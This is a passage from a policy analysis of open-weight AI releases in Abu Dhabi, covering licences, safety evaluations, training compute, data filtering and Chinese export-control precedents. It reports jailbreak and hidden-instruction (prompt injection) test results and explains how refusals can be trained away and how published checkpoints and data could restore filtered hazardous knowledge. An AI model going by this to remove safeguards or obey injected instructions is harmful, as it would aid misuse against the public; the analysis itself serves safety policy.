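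The team ran the same tests on other developers' models, including TII's. Falcon-H1-34B gave safe answers to 79.9% of the general questions, slightly fewer than Jais 2 70B, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B gave safe answers to 86.3%. Jais 2 70B averaged 88.7% across all the Arabic safety tests, almost no improvement on the 88.4% scored by the Llama-based Jais of 2024.

These tests all measure whether a model is willing to give a harmful answer, not how much the answer would help someone cause harm. A model that readily describes a cyberattack may still know too little to carry one out. The report's evaluation chapter covers translation, poetry, religious questions and the interpretation of dreams, but has no section on cyberattack or biological weapons, although G42 has published a frontier safety framework. The August 2026 version of the paper, *Jais 2* (2026), claims "robust safety performance".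 That fairly describes how the chatbot behaves in Arabic, but it does not show that the weights of a much more capable model would be safe to publish.

Jais 2's developers list inappropriate uses of the model, including illegal activity, hate speech and misinformation, but the Apache 2.0 licence does not make this list binding. Using Jais 2 to commit fraud is therefore illegal but does not breach its licence, whereas Falcon-H1's licence also prohibits such use.

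### Hindi, Kazakh and Meta's licence

The same partners applied the Jais method to other countries' languages. MBZUAI credits IFM engineers with contributing to Jais and to Nanda, a Hindi model. The partners also made Sherkala, a Kazakh-language model. Jais is named after the highest mountain in the UAE, and Nanda and Sherkala are named after mountains in India and Kazakhstan.

The full names, Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat and Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat, begin with "Llama" because Meta's licences require this of anyone who distributes a model built from Llama 3 or 3.1. For Nanda, the developers added layers to Meta's 8-billion-parameter model and trained it further on Hindi and English. For Sherkala, they trained a Llama model of the same size on about 45 billion tokens of Kazakh, English, Russian and Turkish. Starting from Llama saved them most of the training needed to give a model general knowledge.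 This matters even more for Kazakh than for Arabic because less Kazakh text is available.

In exchange, they accepted Meta's conditions. The Llama 2 licence, which covers the adapted Jais models, works like this:

- Anyone who passes on Llama 2 or a model derived from it must include a copy of Meta's licence.
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids military uses, weapons development and the creation of malware.
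- Users may not use the model or its output to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family.
- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needs separate permission from Meta.
- Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model.

The last condition gives Meta a clearer remedy for misuse than TII has under the Falcon licence.

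The license labels on these models can be misleading. The OSAI Index, the European index that also assessed Falcon-H1, lists the chat version of the adapted 70B Jais as an Apache 2.0 model with a Llama 2 base. Inception can license its own work under Apache 2.0, but it cannot waive Meta's conditions. Unless the two companies had a separate agreement, a downloader who relied on the Apache label alone would miss Meta's ban on malware. According to the index, users must also complete a consent form to get the weights, which might identify some of them but would not stop someone who gave a false name.

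Meta could not have vetoed the adapted Jais, Nanda or Sherkala, because its licences allow people to modify and redistribute Llama. It could act against Inception only if Inception breached the licence. Meta's main power over such projects is its choice of whether to publish the next base model. The same is true of Alibaba, whose model was the base for the first version of MBZUAI's K2 Think. Jais 3 has made the Abu Dhabi developers less dependent on such decisions, because MBZUAI now supplies the base model.

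Models like Nanda are also a service to partner countries. G42 presented Nanda in Mumbai in September 2024, at a business forum during a visit by Abu Dhabi's crown prince. An Indian ministry that has the weights can keep using the model even if relations with G42 deteriorate, whereas G42 could cut off its access to an API.

G42 could help one country without publishing a model's weights to everyone, either by giving them privately to the partner government or by hosting the model inside that country. Inception42 already offers Siraj through a platform, according to Al-Ittihad. The recipient of a private transfer could leak or misuse the weights. But for a model near a dangerous capability threshold, a private transfer would let G42 keep its promise to a partner without making the model available to any criminal group with enough hardware to run it.

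## K2 and the release of data and code along with weights

MBZUAI publishes much more about its K2 models than TII or G42 publishes about Falcon or Jais. For K2 Horizon, the newest release, the university's IFM has released the weights, the training code, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can use this material to check how IFM built the models. Some of it would also help someone trying to make a more dangerous version.

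### From K2-65B to K2 Horizon

LLM360, an initiative linked to MBZUAI, released the first K2 in 2024, a year before the IFM existed. The model is also known as K2-65B, after its 65 billion weights. LLM360 publishes the code, data and checkpoints for its models along with the weights. The model's Hugging Face repository, LLM360's *K2*, lists an Apache 2.0 licence.

K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, followed in September 2025. MBZUAI made it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. MBZUAI could publish its own additions but not Qwen's training data, which Alibaba had kept private, so an auditor could trace only the last part of K2 Think's training.

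IFM trained its next model, the 70-billion-weight K2-V2, from scratch and released it in December 2025. In *K2-V2* (2025), the institute called it the strongest fully open model and reported that it outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A reasoning version, K2 Think V2, followed in January 2026. Middle East AI News described it as "fully sovereign", presumably because it was no longer built on another company's model.

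K2 Horizon, released on 3 September 2026, is a set of six models. Eric Xing, who founded the IFM and is president of MBZUAI, led the project with Hector Liu, the director of its Silicon Valley laboratory. The sizes in the table come from the technical report that Xing and his IFM colleagues published in November.

| Model | Weights used per token | Download size | Intended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
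| 375B-A23B (flagship) | 23.6 billion | 758 GB | Large servers |
| 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 75 GB | Local servers |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 70 GB | Laptops and local servers |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 18 GB | Phones |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 10 GB | Phones |
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 2.2 GB | Watches and glasses |

The flagship stores 375 billion weights but uses only about 23 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 192 blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks eight for each token. An operator therefore needs enough memory for the whole model, but processing each token takes only as much computing as a much smaller model would need. IFM recommends running it on a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, which a company or a criminal group could rent by the hour. IFM has also published a compressed version of about 230 gigabytes, which scored half a point lower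 than the full model on average across seven tests.

K2 Horizon relies more on foreign models than the word "sovereign" implies. About 10 trillion tokens of its training text are synthetic, much of it written by other developers' models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B produced 800 billion tokens of worked mathematics and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b another 424 billion. For later stages, IFM also collected examples from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and from DeepSeek. If the leading developers stopped publishing weights, IFM would have to train its next models on text from weaker or older models, or pay for access to closed models on their owners' terms.

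### What IFM promised and what it has published

MBZUAI announced that every K2 Horizon model was "released fully open, with weights, code, training data, and methodology". The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story on the release under the headline *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

IFM had not yet released the data and training code for its flagship model. In the model card for a compressed version, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the institute wrote that it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". Its card for a smaller model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, described the same materials as already public. IFM labeled its 32B release "Stage 1", as in IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-Stage1-GGUF*, which suggests that it had not finished training the model.

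The German technology site KIberblick tried the links the next day. Its article *K2 Horizon: sechs Modelle unter Apache 2.0* (2026) found the Apache licence on all six model cards, but the linked datasets returned an access error and did not appear among IFM's 17 public datasets. The site reasonably concluded that IFM had announced the datasets before making them available, and that this was not fraud.

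IFM has since delivered most of what it promised.

| Material | Flagship on 4 September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public | Public |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Promised | 68 for the flagship, 380 across all six models |
| Pre-training data | Linked, but not accessible | Five datasets totalling 21.6 terabytes |
| Data for later training stages | Mid-training data linked, but not accessible | Programs for generating the data, but not the data itself |
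| Training code | Promised | Public, among 17 code repositories |

The release still lacks the data for mid-training and post-training, the later stages in which IFM taught the models to use tools and carry out long tasks. IFM says others can regenerate this data with its published programs. But those programs use other models to write examples, and the models' output varies between runs, so an outsider could repeat the method and get a similar model but not the same one. K2 Horizon still counts as fully open because publishing the recipes for the data is enough to qualify.

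The two-month delay did no harm in this case, but it meant that IFM published the weights, which it could not take back, before outsiders had the material they would need to examine them. A developer worried about dangerous capabilities would release that material first.

### How capable the flagship is

The flagship is a strong open-weight model, but it was not the leader even at release. IFM compared it with Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 and with closed models including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna.

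| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 (open) | GPT 5.6 Luna (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| SWE Bench Pro (software engineering) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 |
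| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |

K2 Horizon did best at using tools and worst on expert science, where GLM 5.2 scored more than twice as high on one test. K2 Horizon is half the size of GLM 5.2, so it is cheaper to run.

The comparison was already slightly out of date. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3's weights had come out in late August, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on the same day as K2 Horizon.

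Independent testing by the firm Artificial Analysis supports the general picture. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports that the flagship scored 47 on the firm's Intelligence Index on release day, 30 points more than its predecessor. A point on the index doesn't represent the same gain in capability at every level, but IFM clearly closed much of the gap to the leading open models in less than a year. At that pace, its models could reach a dangerous capability threshold within a generation or two.

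None of these tests measures hacking or weapons knowledge directly, but Terminal-Bench is the closest to hacking because attackers also work at a command line. AISI had found GLM 5.2 several months behind the best closed models on cyberattack tasks, and K2 Horizon scored below GLM 5.2 on Terminal-Bench. K2 Horizon probably gave attackers little they could not already download, but this is a guess based on a general test.

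### How much computing the training took

Regulators and researchers often use training compute as a rough guide to capability. The standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight.

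IFM trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training and 1.9 trillion in mid-training. The model uses 23.6 billion weights per token, so training took about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. The table gives estimates calculated the same way for other Abu Dhabi models, using about 12 trillion tokens for K2-V2 and 3.5 trillion for TII's Falcon 180B.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
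|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | about 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 6.9 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |

By this measure, the flagship took about half as much computing as K2-V2 and less than the 32B model in its own family. It also took less than Falcon 180B, which is three years older and far weaker, so compute is a poor guide to capability here. All five models fall below 10^25 operations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

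The formula leaves several things out:

- **Long texts.** The formula ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. IFM trained the flagship on sequences of up to 524,288 tokens. From the model's published dimensions, this could add more than a third to the total if each sequence was one unbroken document.
- **Post-training.** Fine-tuning the flagship on 330 billion tokens of examples added about 2%. IFM also trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, and then merged them.
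- **Discarded work.** When training became unstable, IFM went back to an earlier checkpoint. It did this 40 times during the flagship's pre-training, besides many routine restarts.
- **Other models' computing.** Qwen3-32B used about 5 × 10^22 operations just to write its 800 billion tokens of mathematics, and the formula also omits what Alibaba spent on training it.

It is also uncertain which weights to count. The technical report's figure of 23.6 billion excludes the weights that turn tokens into numbers and back. *K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide from vLLM, which makes software for running models, includes them, for a total of 26.7 billion. This raises the estimate to 2.7 × 10^24.

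The last omission on the list matters most for safety policy. A developer can improve its model a great deal by training it on text written by stronger models, at a fraction of what those models cost to train. IFM could therefore reach a dangerous capability threshold with a training run that appears modest.

### What the safety tests cover

When IFM released K2-V2, it reported that about 86% of the model's responses were safe across 72 adversarial tests. It also published a risk analysis for K2 Think V2. The K2 Horizon report allows a better comparison between generations, because IFM ran K2-V2 and the new flagship on nearly the same prompts with the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

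The chat tests consisted of 88 tasks with about 16,500 prompts, and both models averaged 90.1%. K2 Horizon, the more capable of the two, was much better at answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, where its score rose from 63.7% to 80.0%. But it was less guarded against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), where its score fell from 96.7% to 91.8%, and on cybersecurity and privacy, where its score fell from 91.1% to 82.8%.

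In Xing's report, IFM openly identifies offensive hacking as the weakest area among direct requests for harm, with a score of 76% on a test of cyberattack assistance. By contrast, the flagship refused 99.5% of harmful requests about Emirati subjects such as government bodies, members of the royal family and critical infrastructure. The prompts differ, so the exact gap means little, but IFM seems to have trained the model more thoroughly on local sensitivities than on hacking, much as the Jais team did.

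The results were worse when the model could use tools. IFM connected it to a browser, a file system and a coding environment and gave it 311 tasks, 254 of them malicious. The table shows how often each model avoided giving usable help with the malicious tasks.

| Malicious tasks | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (194) | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
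| Instructions hidden in web pages, files or tool outputs (40) | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| All, including 20 that escalate over several rounds (254) | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |

K2 Horizon gave usable help in about four of every ten malicious tasks. It refused 23% of explicit requests to run malicious code, and the other models did comparably badly. On malicious tasks involving files, it refused 30% of requests, while GLM-5.2 refused 85%. IFM attributes these failures to "shallow safety", meaning that the model recognises the vocabulary of an attack but often misses the harm in an action described in neutral terms. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged most of these tasks, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

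IFM concluded that its results do not support unattended use of any of the six models as agents. It advised keeping a human in the loop for consequential actions and limiting the model's access to files and code. This is good advice for a bank or a ministry, but the Apache 2.0 license does not require users to follow it.

Like the Jais tests, these mostly measure willingness to help. The agent tasks also show whether K2 Horizon can finish fairly ordinary harmful jobs, but not whether it could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. IFM excluded help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its evaluation, and neither the launch announcement nor the flagship's compressed-model card mentions such a test. The safety chapter describes no attempt to retrain the model for malicious purposes, and IFM notes that its scores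 are probably optimistic because no attacker adapted to the model's answers.

An outside institute could download the weights and run the missing tests, but only after the release. IFM may have run its own safety tests before September, but it published them two months after releasing the weights. A separate question is whether G42's frontier safety framework covers K2.

### Eric Xing's case for openness

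Xing argues for releasing data and code mainly on scientific grounds. In the launch announcement, he said that progress in AI depends on people being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API". He told tbreak, a technology site, that "open source is much more than open weights", because other scientists need to see the data, follow the method and reproduce the result. Most open-weight releases, including Falcon and Jais, don't meet that standard.

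He also argues on moral grounds that the most important technology of the age should be "built with the world, not kept from it", and he credits the UAE with choosing to build AI rather than wait for it. MBZUAI goes further in its announcement and presents the release as cementing the UAE's leadership in AI.

The scientific argument for publishing data and checkpoints is strong. One practical objection, as tbreak pointed out, is that few people have the computing power to reproduce a frontier model. At 40% of an H200's peak speed, the flagship's 2.4 × 10^24 operations would take about 1.7 million processor-hours, or roughly $5 million at $3 an hour, which is more than most university departments can afford. But the 0.9B model would cost about $60,000 on the same assumptions, so an ordinary research group could test much of IFM's method on a small scale.

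A more serious objection is that Xing's argument sets no limit on what should be released. He does not say what IFM would do with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and nothing in his reasoning distinguishes such a model from K2 Horizon. Science does not require unlimited release. Biologists also value reproducible results, yet many accept limits on publishing methods for making a virus more dangerous.

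### What data and checkpoints offer auditors

An auditor with the training data can look for dangerous material directly. IFM's collection includes biomedical papers from PubMed Central and patents as well as ordinary web pages. IFM describes filters for web text that deal with language, web addresses, quality, duplicates and personal information, but it describes none of these filters as aimed at weapons-related biology. An auditor could count the documents that cover a hazardous technique, remove them, retrain one of the small models and measure what knowledge it had lost. With Falcon-H1, the auditor could only ask questions and guess whether a wrong answer reflected missing knowledge or a tendency to withhold it.

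Checkpoints show when a model acquired an ability. The flagship scored 70.7% on GPQA Diamond after the first stage of mid-training, about 78% after the second and third, and 84.9% after the fourth. Someone could run a test of biological knowledge on the same four checkpoints, see at which stage it improved, and then look at IFM's recipe for that stage. This would be very useful to a developer that wanted to leave a dangerous skill out of its next model.

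Comparisons between model sizes are also unusually well controlled. IFM trained the 3.7B and 36B-A4B models on identical batches of text in the same order, and did the same with the 7B and 32B. If researchers find a dangerous ability in only the larger model of a pair, they can rule out a difference in pre-training data as the cause.

IFM found that the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint during mid-training, though its training loss (the measure of error that developers watch) showed nothing unusual. The score had recovered by the next checkpoint. A safety tester who examined only the low-scoring checkpoint would have badly underestimated the model.

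None of this requires a public release. IFM could give a safety institute the data, checkpoints and weights in confidence before deciding whether to publish them. But IFM would then choose its own auditors, whereas anyone can examine a public release, including critics IFM would not have invited. That is a good reason to publish everything if a model is not dangerous, but if it might be, only private access gives auditors a chance to stop the release.

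### Rebuilding a model without its safeguards

As with any open-weight model, training away K2 Horizon's refusals requires only the final weights, so the published data is almost no help. The earlier checkpoints make it slightly more convenient, because a user can start from one with less safety training. However, IFM mixed conversations and instructions into mid-training, so some of these checkpoints may already refuse certain requests.

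Full openness matters more when the safeguard is a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose IFM removed weapons-related biology from the training data of a future K2. Someone with only the finished weights would have to teach the model an entire subject, which is slow and tends to damage what it already knows. If they also had the pre-training checkpoints, the rest of the data and the training code, they could add the missing papers and resume training from an earlier checkpoint, which would undo the safeguard.

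K2 Horizon's checkpoints are well suited to this. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch changes the weights, as training goes on. IFM kept it at its peak until the end of pre-training for every model except the smallest, so the larger models' pre-training checkpoints still take in new material readily. Repeating the first and longest stage of the flagship's mid-training would take about a sixteenth of the model's total computing by the formula, or around $300,000 on the earlier assumptions. That cost would deter a lone amateur but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. If IFM also published its filter, either could see from the rules what to restore.

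The software for reinforcement learning is probably the part of the release most useful for cyberattacks. IFM built programs that turn real code changes from GitHub into practice tasks, each with an automatic check on whether the model succeeded. About 64,000 of these tasks passed validation, and IFM used the best 38,000 for training. The same method suits hacking, because a program can check whether a break-in worked. A skilled team could write its own version or adapt other free software, so IFM's code would only save it time.

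The hardest case would be if IFM withheld the weights of a dangerous model but kept its promise to publish everything else. Anyone with a few million dollars could then use the data and code to train a close equivalent. Withholding the weights would keep the model from most criminals but not from many states or large companies. To keep it from them too, IFM would have to withhold some of the data or code. It would need to decide this early, because each checkpoint it published during training would leave others with less training to do themselves.

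IFM already withholds the mid-training and post-training data for K2 Horizon, although it has published the programs that produce that data. The end of pre-training would also be a natural place to stop with a more dangerous model. IFM could release the general pre-training data, which researchers value most, and keep the later data, programs and weights private.

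## Meta, Moonshot and Beijing's draft controls as precedents for holding back

No Gulf developer has publicly had to decide whether to release the weights of a dangerous model, but others have come closer. In 2026 Meta kept its strongest models closed and published a much smaller one. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from a model's training data before publishing the weights. China's government drafted export controls that would cover some open-weight releases.

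### Meta's closed flagship and small open model

For years Meta's Llama models were the best-known American open-weight models, and Inception built several Jais models on them. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model that reasons step by step, without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would offer API access only to selected partners, which made Muse Spark harder to access than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

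In its safety report on Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had probably reached the "high risk" category of its frontier safety framework before it added safeguards. After adding them, Meta rated the remaining risk acceptable for "Muse Spark's deployment within Meta AI", the company's assistant.

That rating would not apply to an open release, because users could remove or bypass the safeguards. The high-risk rating given before the safeguards were added is the better guide to the risk that publishing the weights would have posed.

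The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, also reached the high-risk level before mitigation. In July Meta (2026) said it was releasing the model because safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area.

Still, Meta may have kept the weights for commercial reasons rather than because of the biology finding. According to *Life After Llama*, it had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI in 2025 and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That spending gave Meta a reason to keep the model from competitors. By August, Meta was planning to open a later version, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. If the high-risk finding was why Meta withheld the weights in April, Meta would need to explain what made Muse Spark 1.2 safer to publish.

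Meta made these decisions itself. Meta's report on a related release, Muse Spark Contemplating, covers the internal process that led to deployment. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define the safety criteria for the company's models. Part of the decision would then move away from the people building the models but stay inside the company.

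Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, released under Apache 2.0 and distilled from Muse, meaning it was trained to imitate that larger model. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the open model scored 35 on the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2.

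MBZUAI's K2 Horizon flagship scored 47 on the same index a month later, so MBZUAI has already published a model that scores well above the one Meta gave away, though below the one Meta kept. The index measures general ability and is only a rough guide to biological risk.

A developer in Abu Dhabi could copy this arrangement fairly easily. TII already publishes only small models, and IFM builds small versions alongside its flagship. But a distilled model can pick up hazardous knowledge from its teacher model, so the small model would need its own tests.

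### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot instead released its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 after trying to make it worse at hacking. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

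The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtering reduced the model's gain over its predecessor by about a sixth, from a potential 57.5 points to 48. This was a modest restraint, and the new model is still more concerning than the earlier one.

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, published in the summer, had already given reason for concern. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack in a test by government agencies. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. According to The Decoder, AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. These results may have prompted Moonshot to filter its next model, but the only evidence is the order of events.

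Moonshot also had a commercial reason to keep publishing. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build one of its models, and that the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi for some of its simpler work. Customers like these can switch to another open-weight model if Moonshot stops releasing its own.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, 12 days after the launch. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the model led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Any drawbacks of Moonshot's filtering did not prevent the model from ranking first.

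### How data filtering works

Filtering starts with a decision about what the model should not know. The developer then has to find that material among billions of documents, which takes too long to do with a careful check of each one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues describe a cheaper method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025):

1. A simple program searches every document for terms associated with the hazardous subject.
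2. A second, more accurate model reads the documents that contain those terms and judges whether they are really hazardous. A school lesson on viruses should pass, while a paper on making one more dangerous should not.
3. The developer removes the documents that fail and trains the model on the rest.
4. Testers check that the model has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept its other abilities.

The filtering itself added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, so cost is a poor excuse for not doing it.

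Filtering training data should last longer than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model material it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents relevant to biological weapons. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. These models resisted the attack much better than models with safeguards added after training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Evidence of this kind underlies the tenfold advantage reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

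However, the computing for the attack would cost less than $30. By the formula used earlier for K2 Horizon, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one H200 processor at $3 an hour. Collecting the text would be the hard part for an attacker. The experiment does not show what a patient team could do with better material and several thousand dollars.

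O'Brien and colleagues also confirmed that a filtered model can still use hazardous information provided in its prompt. This weakness is more serious for agents, which can search the web for some of what the developer removed.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

The knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous is fairly specialised, and a model that lacks most of it can still be useful to doctors and students. Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. A programmer who fixes a memory error needs to understand the same flaw as an attacker who exploits it, and a system administrator uses many of the same commands as an intruder.

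Moonshot could remove guides to breaking into networks, but it could not remove programming without ruining a model that companies buy for programming. That probably explains much of the remaining 81%, though a light filter would have had the same effect. Because the model can still program, an attacker who retrains Kimi K3.1 Pro starts with most of the necessary skills. Moonshot's two scores measure the model as released, so they don't show how long the 9.5-point reduction would last under retraining.

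For a Gulf developer, filtering training data therefore looks more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. IFM could do this because it has trained its K2 models from scratch since K2-V2. It would also have to filter the trillions of tokens generated for it by other developers' models. Because IFM usually publishes its data and checkpoints, others could more easily add the missing material back.

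### What Beijing has proposed

Meta and Moonshot chose their own limits, whereas China's government has proposed imposing some on its developers. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, lists 23 of them under AI.

The draft followed months of argument over how open Chinese AI should be. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, noted that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly even by barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussions to growing worry about hacking. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links that worry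 to the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

In Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster considered another possible motive, a concern that open models might help dissidents inside China. He thought this motive unlikely because officials already control the Chinese internet through identity checks and surveillance. The commerce ministry's explanation supports the security motive. In published answers to reporters, its spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure.

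The draft restricts the export of a large model if it meets any one of these conditions, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which works from the official annex:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A restricted technology needs a licence. According to the ministry's answers, how hard the licence is to get depends on how the model leaves China.

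| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a light version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Installed on other machines abroad | Needs a licence |
| New open-source release | Can get an automatic licence |
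| Already open-source | Outside the controls |

The ministry expects exports that need only an automatic licence to go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. A company that installs a restricted model for one foreign customer could therefore face a stricter review than a company that publishes the same model for everyone. This is backwards as protection against misuse, but it makes more sense as industrial policy, because Beijing wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation argues that these developers' improvements help China compensate for its shortage of advanced chips.

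The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies outright, including AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would restrict exports of AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both. The ban would hardly affect open-weight releases if officials applied it only to specialised hacking tools, but it could stop the strongest ones if they extended it to general models that can write malicious code. The draft also bans models trained on what China calls "core data", but that rule protects the data and has little to do with what the model can do.

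Before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The draft's rules for open releases do not go nearly that far, but they give officials a procedure they could tighten later, perhaps by ending automatic licences for models above a certain level.

One part of the plan took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting a listed technology, and they must keep doing so until the final list takes effect. They must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. This requirement suits an ordinary sale better than an open-weight release, where the developer does not know who will download the model, where they are or how they will use it.

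Registration has not stopped open releases so far. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that both companies had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered some of its models for open release and foreign licensing. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, so the state-linked account may have overstated what the companies received.

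The public comment period closed on 15 November. Token Runner found no final list when it checked on 28 October, and the details could still change.

Beijing's thresholds would fit Abu Dhabi's models poorly. K2 Horizon's flagship has less than a fifth of the parameters needed to reach the 2 trillion threshold, and it took about a fortieth of the operations needed to reach the 10^26 threshold. A later K2 could be dangerous and still fall below both. The top-ten condition would work better because it tracks what a model can do, but none of the three conditions measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

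### Which of these conditions exist in Abu Dhabi

Meta's commercial reason for closing its best model applies to some Abu Dhabi developers more than others. It is strongest at G42, whose subsidiary Inception42 sells AI to governments and large firms. TII had a similar interest in 2023, when it restricted shared hosting of Falcon 180B, but it dropped that restriction the next year. MBZUAI has the most capable open-weight model of the three, so closing would matter most there. But it has the weakest commercial reason to close, because it is a university with much less to sell.

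IFM, in Abu Dhabi, faces a milder form of the competition that keeps Moonshot publishing. It compares its models with Chinese and American rivals and advertises its rank among fully open ones. But a government-backed university does not depend on selling access to K2, so it could survive a delay of several months more easily than a company. Kimi K3.1 Pro's continued lead among open-weight models also suggests that IFM could filter a future K2 without losing its standing.

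Abu Dhabi can almost certainly order restraint, because its government or ruling family backs all three developers. It could probably stop a release with an instruction and would not need an export law. But it would be restraining institutions that it created or supports and whose releases bring it credit, whereas Chinese ministries would be restraining companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax. Even Beijing, which has less of its own reputation tied to any single model, chose automatic licences for open releases.

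The registration rule is probably the easiest part of the Chinese plan for Abu Dhabi to copy. Developers would have to notify an official several weeks before publishing weights, which would be a small burden on them and would give the official time to ask for test results. The rule would help only if the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and IFM left chemical and biological weapons out of its published evaluation of K2 Horizon.

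## Why the weights are released, and whether the reasons hold at dangerous capability

The best-documented reasons for publishing Abu Dhabi's models are to raise the UAE's standing in AI and to win users abroad. These reasons mostly weaken, or become reasons for secrecy, once a model can do serious harm. The strongest argument for publishing such a model anyway is that attackers can already download an equally capable one.

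### The evidence for six motives

The stated reasons for release differ across the three model lines. TII has presented Falcon as a way to widen access to AI and make the UAE a leader in it. G42 and its partners have presented Jais, Nanda and Sherkala as a service to speakers of neglected languages. MBZUAI talks more about science and national independence when it releases a K2 model.

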